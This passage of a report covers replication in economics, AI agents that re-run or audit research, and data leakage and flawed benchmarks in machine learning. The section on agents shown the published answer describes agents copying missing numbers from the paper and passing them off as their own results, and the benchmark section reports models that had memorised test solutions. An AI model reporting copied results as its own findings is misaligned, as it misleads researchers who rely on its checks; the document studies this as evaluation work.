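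The early figures also suggest that compulsory deposit matters by itself. Before 2015, the rate at the *American Journal of Political Science* was more than twice that of the other two journals. Xu and Yang attribute this to a culture of sharing that predated formal mandates, but they also report that the journal had required authors to archive their data since 2012. At *Management Science*, which checks only that packages are complete, 95% of articles with accessible data could be reproduced.

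Part of the measured improvement may also come from old files disappearing. In a separate exercise, Xu and Yang's system tried to download packages for 67 older political science studies that an earlier project had already reproduced. Twelve were no longer publicly available, but all of them ran from copies the project had kept. Some pre-2015 papers that now count as failures may also have had working packages once. Permanent repositories, which most of the new rules require, should make such losses rarer.

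### What a passed check means

Passing the check shows that the package is reasonably complete and that its code produces the published tables. It is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. For example, the grant study's $680 average would pass.

The lab's students work through checklists, and the lab tells them they will not have to do any active programming. With 20 hours of training, they could hardly judge whether an economist should have merged two files differently. The *American Economic Review* published Moretti's article, which contained a sorting mistake, two years after the 2019 policy took effect. The Institute for Replication found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers it examined, most of which came from journals that run authors' code.

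The rules can still reduce errors indirectly. Authors who must produce every table from a single set of programs may notice that a number has changed since an earlier draft. Requiring authors to share their data-cleaning code also lets outsiders inspect the stage where mistakes such as Moretti's arise, though few people do.

There is also little sign that sharing rules discourage *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* cites a study that found no relationship between a journal's data policy and the amount of p-hacking in its articles. This may be because the shared package normally contains the analysis the authors chose and leaves out the ones they abandoned.

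### Confidential data

Where journals enforce their rules, the main remaining obstacle is data that authors are not allowed to share. At *Management Science*, reviewers could not get some or all of the data for 29% of the articles under the new policy. The proportion can be higher in economics. Fišar and colleagues report that 141 of the 303 articles in Herbert and colleagues' full sample from the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* used confidential or proprietary data.

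Sometimes only part of a paper can't be reproduced from its public files. Xu and Yang cite Miguel Rueda's 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia, whose replication package exactly reproduced 31 of the 35 coefficients in the main tables. The other four depended on a survey whose owner restricts access, so a researcher can follow the rules and still leave a table that nobody can check from the public files.

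The AEA once exempted confidential data from its checks. Now the data editor asks whether the authors can provide a private copy. If they can't, the lab may look for a third party who already has access. For example, if the grant study's payroll file could not leave the tax office, another researcher with access could run the economist's code there and report whether the tables matched.

This kind of certification shows that the numbers came from running the code on the real data, which nobody could otherwise confirm. But readers have to trust the person who ran it, and they still can't recode the analysis or try a different sample. Certification also requires someone with access to the data and time to help, and in a small field that person may well know the authors.

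Publishing the code is useful even without the data. A reader who sees a many-to-many merge in the grant study's program has good reason to suspect an error, although only someone with the payroll file could work out how much the merge changed the result.

Authors who cannot publish their data must keep them for at least five years after publication. Corrections to Donohue and Levitt's paper and to Feldstein's took seven or eight years to appear in print, longer than that minimum.

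### Cost, delay and fairness

These checks take a lot of work. The researchers who tested *Management Science*'s packages reported spending more than 6,500 hours on 489 articles, or about 13 hours each. At that rate, the roughly 400 articles a year that the AEA's lab handles would take about 5,300 hours, or the work of about three full-time employees. This estimate is rough because the lab's students may work more slowly than researchers and many packages need a second round.

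The AEA can afford this more easily than most publishers. Moffitt (2008) described the *American Economic Review* as relatively wealthy because an association with 20,000 members backed it. Cornell contributes tuition waivers and computing time. Even so, the data editor expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years. The money cannot go towards checks at less prominent journals, and a monthly meeting where about ten data editors coordinate their work has no funding.

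Smaller journals could follow *Management Science* and check only that packages are complete. On the evidence so far, that would achieve most of the gain in reproducibility for much less money. But it would miss papers whose tables do not match their code, and such papers were common when the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* began running packages. Xu and Yang argue that automation will make full checks affordable, because their system typically took less than ten minutes on a package it could run.

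Delay matters most to young economists who need a publication before a tenure decision. An AEA paper becomes "forthcoming" only after the data editor approves its package, according to the AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next*. The lab can put urgent cases first, and authors can prepare their files before they submit the paper. The *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* now asks for the package when authors resubmit a revision, so part of the work can overlap with refereeing. The data editor's summary gives the number of reports but not how many weeks they take, so it is hard to judge how serious the delays are.

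Some complaints are about fairness. An economist who spent three years running a survey has to give the data to competitors who did none of that work, and an author with research assistants can prepare a package more easily than one without. The AEA's policy gives authors some protection. They keep the copyright to their own data and code, and they only have to let others use the files for replication. Other researchers must also cite the data if they use them in an AEA journal. These terms don't compensate an author whose rival publishes the next paper from the survey first, but if a journal let authors withhold their data, readers would have to accept the results on trust.

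The exemptions for private data are also unfair. Anyone can download a public survey and look for mistakes in a paper that uses it, while a paper based on a company's private records may never be checked again. Third-party checks narrow this gap but don't close it, and authors who want to avoid scrutiny have a reason to prefer private data.

Editors have their own reasons to adopt the rules. Fišar and colleagues cite evidence that economics journals with disclosure policies get more citations than those without, though this may be because better-known journals adopted such policies first. The AEA has also begun to check for more than reproducibility. In August 2026, Rousseau (2026) told members in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that its journals would use an AI tool to look for technical mistakes in papers that had received, or were close to receiving, an invitation to revise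 and resubmit.

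## Checking published economics with AI

The researchers who tested *Management Science*'s packages spent about 13 hours on each article. In September 2026 three economists reported results from software that had worked through the packages of 4,452 articles. Such software uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as an *agent*, meaning that the model can open files, write and run programs, read the output and choose its next step.

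### What the systems do

Suppose an agent receives the grant study's package. It reads the README to find out which program produces which table, installs the software, corrects file paths that exist only on the author's computer, and runs the code. Then it compares the output with the numbers in the article. A student in a data editor's lab does much the same job.

Some systems also look for faults in the work itself. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a test on 25 fabricated results whose numbers matched across the report, the results file and the log. Comparing the numbers exposed none of them, but an AI model that reviewed the work flagged 23 and gave a sound explanation of the fault in 21 cases.

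Other systems get the raw data and a description of the method, but not the original code, and write new code for the analysis. This is called recoding, and the Institute for Replication's teams did it only 23 times.

### Re-running and rebuilding papers

AI agents are now good at re-running complete replication packages. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task was to run the code and report a particular coefficient. Anthropic's Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex for 36%.

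Much of the gap came from programs that Codex could not run, often because an R package was missing or a file path was wrong. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the test was easier than ordinary work, because Alizadeh and colleagues included only results they had reproduced by hand three times, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing.

Two other projects did well. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026), an agent located the data and code behind published estimates, and that code reproduced 279 of 301 printed values exactly. Xu and Yang ran their system on 92 political science studies that use instrumental variables and reproduced 87% of them. The rest failed because their replication packages were incomplete.

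Rebuilding an analysis without the code is harder. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on this task, using 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. An LLM read each paper and described its method, leaving out all the results. A separate agent received the description, the data and the paper's tables with the numbers removed, and had to write code to fill in the tables. The researchers then compared the completed tables with the originals cell by cell.

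The three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right about 85–91% of the time, and the best one got more than 80% of coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original. That is impressive for agents that started from a written description, but it is not accurate enough to prove that a paper is wrong. The papers average 107 coefficients each, so an agent that got 9–15% of the signs wrong would produce 10 to 16 sign mismatches per paper, even though people had already confirmed that the original code produced the published numbers.

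Kohler and colleagues used another agent to find the causes of the mismatches. It attributed most of them to papers that described their methods incompletely, and fewer to agents that misread or ignored the description. A vague description is a fault in the paper, but it is evidence of a coding error only when the text and the code contradict each other.

Rebuilding an analysis could be most useful for older work. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes that the vast majority of social science papers from before the mid-2000s have no replication package, and suggests that an LLM could reconstruct the analysis from the methods section. This would work only where the original data still exist.

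### When the agent can see the published answer

A checker who knows the expected answer may stop looking once it appears. Kohler and colleagues blanked out the results because agents in early versions of their system often copied them directly. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the problem with their ten impossible tasks, where the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. They ran each task three times under three conditions:

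| What the agent received | Claude Code correct | Codex correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, with a prompt to match the paper | 70% | 60% |

When the agents had the paper, they sometimes copied the missing number from it and presented it as their own result. The prompt in the last row was to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones, which is similar to what a professor might tell a research assistant.

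Claude Code scored 100% without the paper, 63% with the paper, and 70% with both the paper and the prompt. Seeing the paper therefore lowered its score, and the prompt did not lower it further. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the prompt because they compare the 70% with the 100%, but those two conditions also differ in whether the agent had the paper. The prompt did lower Codex's score considerably. With only 30 attempts per condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

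Across all 221 tasks, the same prompt raised Claude Code's score slightly. It raised Codex's from 62% to 74%, because Codex gave up less often. Overall accuracy can thus improve even as an agent becomes less trustworthy on the papers that matter most to an auditor. The obvious precaution is to have the agent run the code before it is given any published numbers, and then have an ordinary program compare its results with them.

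### Discrepancies in 3,460 articles

The largest project so far, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), covers the five leading general-interest journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. The researchers downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 and used software to try to reproduce the calculations. The software flagged discrepancies with the findings published in the article or its appendices for 3,460 of the 4,452 articles (78%).

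The 78% figure alone doesn't show how large the discrepancies are or whether any conclusion depends on them, so it doesn't mean that 78% of leading economics papers are wrong. An article contains so many numbers that a low error rate is enough to put most articles on the list. The tables in Kohler and colleagues' 48 papers have an average of 296 entries per paper. If each entry had an independent one-in-200 chance of differing from the code's output, 77% of such papers would contain at least one discrepancy, even without counting the appendices.

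The workflow may also have caused some of the discrepancies. Schwartz and colleagues describe reproduction as partly a check on whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so a mismatch can mean that it has not. They are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases. The appendices are less complete than the articles. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

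The Institute for Replication's much smaller sample suggests that most of the discrepancies are minor. More than 85% of its papers passed when people checked them, and the small mismatches were mostly due to rounding. But its papers date from 2022 and 2023, and most came from journals that run authors' code. Serious mismatches are probably more common among the 4,452 articles, many of which are from years when nobody checked the packages.

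Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much the results of 1,908 articles depend on single observations or other single units in the data. In 963 of the articles, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. The climate study that depended on Uzbekistan shows why this is worth checking. But an article may report dozens of estimates, and one close to zero can easily double. If the grant study estimated an effect of $1 for one region with a standard error of $10, a change to $2.50 would be a meaningless 150% increase. The test measures robustness, so even a large change doesn't show that the code is wrong.

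Software lets researchers try to check far more articles than the dozens or hundreds covered by many earlier studies of reproducibility. Schwartz and colleagues mention a similar effort in finance, in which Muravyev reconstructed the main results of 1,328 articles from the underlying databases. People would have to examine a random sample of the flags to turn the count of 3,460 into an error rate.

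### A benchmark for error checkers

To find out how many errors a checker misses, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. Two economists at the University of Zurich built a test of this kind because they had many papers that nobody had time to read. Their Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project used AI to write 1,000 empirical papers on public policies between January and April 2026. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa 2026) describes APE as a platform where papers by AI agents compete in a tournament against papers by people.

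In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) classified the errors that a policy evaluation can contain, then measured *recall*, the share of known errors that a checker finds. Recall was around 30% with the first "reasoning" models, about 18 months before the September 2026 paper. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold within a year.

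For comparison, medical reviewers found 29% of the major errors planted in the first test paper of the *BMJ* trial, and people found 60% of planted errors across nine spreadsheet experiments. The tasks differ too much to compare the rates exactly, but 99% is far above both.

The 99% recall applies only to papers with a single known error. It falls when a paper contains several, as real papers often do. All the errors come from a list that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott drew up themselves, and they don't claim it is complete.

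The checkers' confidence scores are also poorly calibrated. If findings given 95% confidence were right 95% of the time, an editor could accept those and send only the less certain ones to a person. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that the scores are not yet good enough to show when human review is unnecessary.

An older benchmark, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to cause a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the known errors. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to current systems. The test would still be worth repeating with current models, because errors that authors made and referees missed are more realistic than errors chosen from a list.

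### Why high recall is not enough

A checker could find every error by flagging every paper, so its usefulness also depends on its *precision*, the share of its reports that are right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall.

Suppose a journal checks 100 papers, and 10 of them contain a grave error. A checker with 99% recall flags 9.9 of the 10 on average. If it also raises a false alarm on 20% of the 90 sound papers, it flags another 18. That makes 27.9 flagged papers, of which only 9.9, or 35%, are truly faulty. The table shows how the result changes with other rates:

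| Recall | False-alarm rate | Faulty papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 58% | 9.9 | 52.2 | 16% |
| 99% | 20% | 9.9 | 18.0 | 35% |
| 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 92% |
| 70% | 1% | 7.0 | 0.9 | 89% |

The 58% in the top row comes from an experiment on astronomy code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a set of software changes, some with a planted defect and 69 with none. Of the 47 defects that reached an AI reviewer, models caught between 31 and 46. They also rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects but also rejected the most sound changes (40 of 69, or 58%). It appears to be the same model that reached 99% in the economics benchmark.

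The astronomers chose that model anyway, which was reasonable because they only have to look again when it wrongly rejects their own code. But when an outsider publishes a list of errors in someone else's papers, a false alarm damages a reputation, so a checker with 70% recall and few false alarms would be the better choice.

Running a checker repeatedly, or combining several, finds more errors but also raises more false alarms, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound papers on each run, independently of its other runs, ten runs will flag about 40% of sound papers at least once. But some apparent false alarms are real errors. The same study's auditor found several defects in test material that its creators had believed to be clean.

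In the invented journal, a clean result is more informative to the editor than a flag. Of the 72.1 papers that the checker passed, only 0.1 are faulty, or about one in 700. That rate depends on the checker's 99% recall, which it would be unwise to assume for a real paper with several unfamiliar errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, treats each reported fault as a lead for a person to follow up. It also warns that a failed attempt to break a claim doesn't prove the claim, and that an error will go undetected if the AI that did the work and the AI that checks it share the misconception behind it.

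People therefore still have to check which flagged errors are real. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce social science papers and find coding errors. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it. With more recent agents, assisted teams might well outperform teams without AI.

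### AI-written papers and accepted papers

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also ran an AI checker on the 1,000 papers their project had generated. All of them contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, according to *The Economist*, as quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026). Some of the severe errors invalidated the main result.

False alarms can't account for most of that figure. If the checker caught 99% of the papers with severe errors and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, 842 flags would mean that about 81% of all the papers checked had severe errors. Even with a false-alarm rate of 58%, the share would be about 64%.

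For a comparison with human work, *The Economist* asked Refine, a company that checks research, to examine 100 papers. Refine chose them at random from those accepted by the five leading journals in the first nine months of 2026. It used several AI models, and a human reviewer looked over the serious errors. Refine reported 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper. One paper in ten had at least one grave error, and the other problems concerned interpretation or inconsistencies between the tables and the text.

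Random sampling makes this one of the better estimates for current papers at leading journals. With a sample of 100, the true share could be from about 5% to 18%, even if every judgement was correct. The estimate is lower than the Institute for Replication's figure of about a quarter, but the institute counted coding errors that could affect a claim, many of which were not grave.

*The Economist* warned that the checks of AI-written and human-written papers are not directly comparable. The two exercises used different checkers and definitions, and only Refine's is described as including a human reviewer. The human papers had also passed peer review, whereas the project's papers were everything the agents had written. A fair comparison would require running the same checker on the AI papers and on manuscripts economists had just submitted, without revealing which were which.

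Even so, the gap between 84% and 10% is too large for differences in method alone to explain. Relying on an AI-written policy evaluation that nobody has checked is therefore risky. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott make the same argument about their own papers, saying that producing research at scale is a bad idea if it is full of errors.

### An audit of two economists

In October 2026 an anonymous author published an AI audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez, Gabriel Zucman and their co-authors. Saez and Zucman, of the University of California, Berkeley, study inequality and argue for higher taxes on the very rich. The website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, lists 2,035 problems. It grades 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number, and 69% of the papers have at least one problem with that grade.

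Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, audited each paper separately. They recomputed the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third agent then tried to refute each finding, discarded the ones it refuted, looked for problems that both auditors had missed, and graded the rest. Using two auditors should catch more of the errors, but the third agent must then remove the false alarms from both. The description of the method includes no mention of a human check.

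The economist Tyler Cowen made the audit famous by linking to it on his blog. In a post with the same title as the website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) called the survey "both extensive and thorough" and demanded a "radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments based on it.

The audit covers only one group of authors, so it can't show whether their work is worse than anyone else's. Its 2,035 problems come to about 15 per paper, while Refine found 42 per paper in a random sample from the leading journals. The two counts used different methods, but they show that a large total means little without a control group. An auditor who wanted to know whether Saez and Zucman were unusually careless would have run the same agents on papers by economists who reach the opposite conclusions about inequality.

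The audit reports that of 722 major and moderate problems that clearly lean one way, 703 (97%) make the paper's claim look stronger than it should. Authors who recheck only unwelcome results would leave more errors in their favour, but not such a high share. In the earlier example of 250 bugs, even authors who rechecked every unwelcome result and no welcome one would leave only 77% of the surviving bugs in their favour.

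The grading may be part of the explanation. The third agent ranked problems by how far they undermined the paper's headline claim. A mistake that made the claim look too weak would not undermine it, so the agent may have graded it as minor, or the auditors may never have looked for it. The authors' judgement calls may also lean consistently in one direction, which would be a fair criticism but a different one from having made 703 errors.

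### Errors and disagreements

Many of the problems on the website are not errors in the sense of code or text that is wrong. A few examples show the range:

- A paper on a British wealth tax assumes that everyone worth more than £100 million already pays income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth. According to the audit, the study it cites puts the figure at 1.2% for people worth £100 million to £1 billion, and using that figure would cut the revenue from £10 billion to £8 billion. Anyone can look this up, and if the audit is right, it is a mistake.
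- Another paper counts all corporate tax as paid by shareholders. Government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. Under their rules, the fall in the top 1%'s tax rate since 1950 is 8–10 points instead of 13. This is a disagreement about method, and economists have long argued about who bears the tax.
- The auditors could not rebuild the same paper's numbers from the public files. The files may be incomplete, or the agents may have failed.
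- A study of holding companies has Swedish data only from 2000. This is a limitation, and no correction could remove it.

The audit grades the last two as moderate problems and counts them towards the total just as it would a wrong number. Its total therefore mixes errors that an author should correct, like the range error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, with choices that another economist would have made differently, like their weighting. Someone would have to sort all 2,035 findings into these two groups before the total meant much.

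Agents also make it easy to search for an analysis that breaks a result. *Replication reflections*, a set of slides on re-analysis, calls this "negative fishing" and recommends that critics justify a new analysis before they know its result. Alizadeh and colleagues found that a prompt could push an agent towards the published answer. An instruction to find problems might push an agent away from it, but their experiment did not test this.

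Specialists who read a similar audit in astronomy found problems with it. Its creators announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the errors came from 659 papers, and that about 50,000 papers had received only a shallow screening for signs such as chatbot text and retractions. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of the reported errors that concerned papers he knew. The first on the list was a claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but he didn't consider it an error because evidence supported the claim. A handful of cases can't establish the audit's precision, but they show that a finding can pass an AI review and still be rejected by a specialist.

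### The right of reply

Zucman replied the day after Cowen's post that other researchers had long scrutinised the work and that "our code and data are public" (quoted in Kelkar (2026), *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*). He also called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job. The public files count in his favour, since the audit depended on them. Years of scrutiny are a weaker defence, because critics seldom read code line by line, and the errors in Moretti's article were also in a public archive.

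Still, nobody could have answered the findings themselves in a day. At an hour each, all 2,035 would take one person about a year of full-time work. AI has made accusations much easier to produce than to answer, so anyone who publishes them has a stronger duty to check them first.

According to Kelkar, the auditor did not publish the audit's own data or code. Kelkar quotes the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who welcomes cheap replication but insists that replications be replicable too. Pielke considers the missing files reason enough to ignore the audit. That goes a little too far, because readers can check some findings, such as the 1.2% tax figure, without them. But the audit's totals deserve no weight until an outsider can test a random sample of the findings.

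Better procedures already exist. The Institute for Replication, for example, sends its reports to the original authors before releasing them. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* presents AI audits of 50 applied mathematics papers and links each audit to the code and calculations behind its findings. It defers any claims about precision, recall or how common errors are until the papers' authors and outside experts have judged the findings.

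Kelkar expects AI checks to help when authors and critics cooperate, and to produce endless papers and counter-papers when they don't. Which is more likely depends partly on when the check happens. An economist who runs an agent before submitting a paper can fix a bad merge in private and dismiss a false alarm in a minute. The AEA's new tool will check papers while the authors are still revising them, so they will have a reason to correct real errors and a chance to explain false alarms before readers see either.

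## What machine-learning research can learn from economics

In machine learning, a program learns from examples how to make predictions. A researcher might give it data on thousands of firms, including which ones went bankrupt, and have it predict bankruptcies among firms it has not seen. The program learns from the *training set*, and the researcher keeps back a *test set* to measure its accuracy. Each fact the program uses to make a prediction, such as a firm's size or debt, is a *feature*, and the outcome to predict, here bankruptcy, is the *label*.

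Many machine-learning papers depend on a test score, much as an economics paper depends on a coefficient. A mistake can raise the score without causing an error message. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) notes that one common type of mistake often goes unnoticed because its main symptom is unusually high accuracy. Researchers have little reason to be suspicious of the result they were hoping for.

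### Predicting coin flips

That type of mistake is called *data leakage*. Information from the test data or the outcome reaches the model during training and inflates its measured accuracy. *Common pitfalls*, part of the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, demonstrates it with random data. Suppose 10,000 random numbers describe each of 200 firms, and a coin flip decides whether each firm goes bankrupt. Nobody can predict coin flips, so a model's accuracy on new firms should be about 50%.

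With so many features and so few firms, the researcher keeps only the 25 features most closely related to bankruptcy. If the researcher chooses them using all 200 firms and then splits the data, the model's test accuracy is 76%. If the researcher splits the data first and chooses the features using only the training firms, the test accuracy is 50%.

The 26 extra points come from chance correlations that the training and test sets share. Across 200 firms, the correlation between a random feature and a coin flip is typically about 1/√200, or 0.07, in either direction. The 25 most strongly correlated of 10,000 features have correlations of roughly 0.21 or more. Because the researcher used every firm to select these features, the chance correlations also exist in the test set and raise the model's score there. If the researcher had used only the training firms, the chance correlations would not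 carry over to the test set.

A significance test would not help. By default, the library puts a quarter of the rows in the test set, so 76% means 38 correct answers out of 50. Random guessing would do that well about once in 6,500 attempts. Re-running the code would not help either, because the program fixes its random numbers and so produces 76% every time.

Genetic datasets are similar, with thousands of genes and few patients. In *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) tried to predict early births from gene activity in the blood of 165 pregnant women in Calgary. They chose the genes without using data from the women they would test the model on. They measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random woman who gave birth early above a random woman who did not. Guessing gives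 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their best model scored 0.99 on the women it had learned from, 0.54 on the other Calgary women and 0.50 on a separate group in Detroit. With a gap that large, even a small leak of test data into training could have made a useless model look promising.

### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

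- *The training and test data are not properly separate.* The researcher may have no test set, prepare or select features using all the data, or leave copies of the same row in both sets.
- *A feature gives away the answer.* One study used blood-pressure drugs as a feature for predicting high blood pressure.
- *The test data do not match the claim.* A model that is supposed to work on new patients may be tested on other images of the same patients, or a model that is supposed to forecast may learn from data later than the test period.

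Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage and together identified 294 affected papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

These totals can't show how common leakage is, because researchers are more likely to review a field if they already suspect a problem. One review of legal studies supplies 156 of the 648 papers. Twenty of the listed reviews state how many papers they examined, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. The rate in individual reviews ranges from 15% in one of neuroimaging to 100% in two others. The overall rate may still be too low for the papers covered, because most reviewers read only the articles, not the code.

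### The civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan also read the code in one field, the prediction of civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. Several papers claimed that more complex models predicted wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on civil war prediction that had a separate test set and complete data and code available.

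Four of the 12 papers had errors, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better. If four papers had errors at random, the chance of it being those four would have been one in 495. More likely, complex models are better at picking up leaked information, so the leak produced their advantage.

One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others had misused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and the fourth had used features that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and according to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading them.

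Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any measure of uncertainty. One paper without leakage reported an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true figure could plausibly be between 0.66 and 0.95.

Researchers are still finding models whose lead shrinks or disappears once data leakage is fixed. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, published in January 2026, re-examined a study that had added artificial patients resembling real ones before splitting its data. Some of the artificial patients in the training set could therefore be close copies of people in the test set. When the data was split first, every model did much worse, and the model that had ranked first lost its lead. *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*,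 from August 2026, reports a similar comparison on social media posts. Fixing the leakage cut a complex model's score from 0.960 to 0.670 and logistic regression's from 0.686 to 0.658, shrinking the complex model's lead from 0.274 to 0.012.

### Which leaks matter most

Two studies deliberately introduced mistakes and measured how much each mistake raised the AUC. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 datasets, and *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used eight. The table shows the average effects in hundredths of an AUC point.

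| Mistake | Increase in AUC (hundredths) | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling features using all the data | Less than 0.5 | Roth |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | About 0 | Sharma |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set | 1.5 | Sharma |
| Choosing features using all the data | 1.9 | Sharma |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, using all the data | 2.4 | Sharma |
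| Choosing among models by their test scores | 4.0 | Roth |
| Reporting the best of ten random starts | 4.5 | Roth |

Leakage does the most harm when it reveals test labels or lets the researcher choose the best of several results. Leakage from rescaling the data, a common textbook example, has little effect.

But averages hide differences between datasets and between models. Choosing features using all the data added 26 percentage points of accuracy in the coin-flip example, where features outnumbered rows by 50 to one. Roth found almost no effect in ordinary datasets and an average effect of 1.8 hundredths where features were numerous relative to rows. In Sharma's tests, copied rows raised the AUC of random forests, a complex method, by 2.6 hundredths, but that of logistic regression by only 0.7 hundredths.

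The near-zero effect of filling gaps seems to conflict with the civil-war papers. Sharma filled each gap with the median of its column, which ignores the outcome. More elaborate methods can use the outcome to estimate a missing value, so the filled-in number carries information about the label. Both studies used tabular data, so their results may not apply to images or text.

### Lucky runs and weak baselines

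Training usually involves random numbers, so a different seed can change the result. If a method's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A researcher who compares the best of ten runs of a new method with a single run of an old one will tend to find an improvement even if the two methods are equally good. Roth found that this advantage disappeared in datasets with 5,000 rows or more.

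The old method, called the *baseline*, can also be at a disadvantage because the researcher spent less time adjusting its settings. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which new methods were often no better than existing ones after a more thorough search for good settings. A weak baseline is a poor choice of method, not a coding error, unless the paper says both methods got equal treatment. It is hard to spot because the baseline's program runs correctly and just produces a low score.

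### Shared tests with wrong answers

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, shared sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A wrong recorded answer or a bug in the scoring program affects every paper that uses the benchmark. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every problem correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores 97% must have given some of the same wrong answers.

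SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws.

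Most of these flaws made the tests too strict. For example, one test required a function named get_annotation, although that name did not appear in the problem description. The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%.

Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI tested three models from different companies, and each could recite details of certain problems or their official solutions. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which also suggested that it had seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

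OpenAI examined only problems that a model had trouble with. Such an audit is good at finding tests that reject correct solutions but will mostly miss tests that accept wrong ones. Similarly, economists who recheck only disappointing results will mostly miss errors that produced the results they hoped for.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 problems to be broken, and human engineers put the number at 249. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too lenient. For 9.4% of the problems, overly lenient tests were the fault the engineers chose most often.

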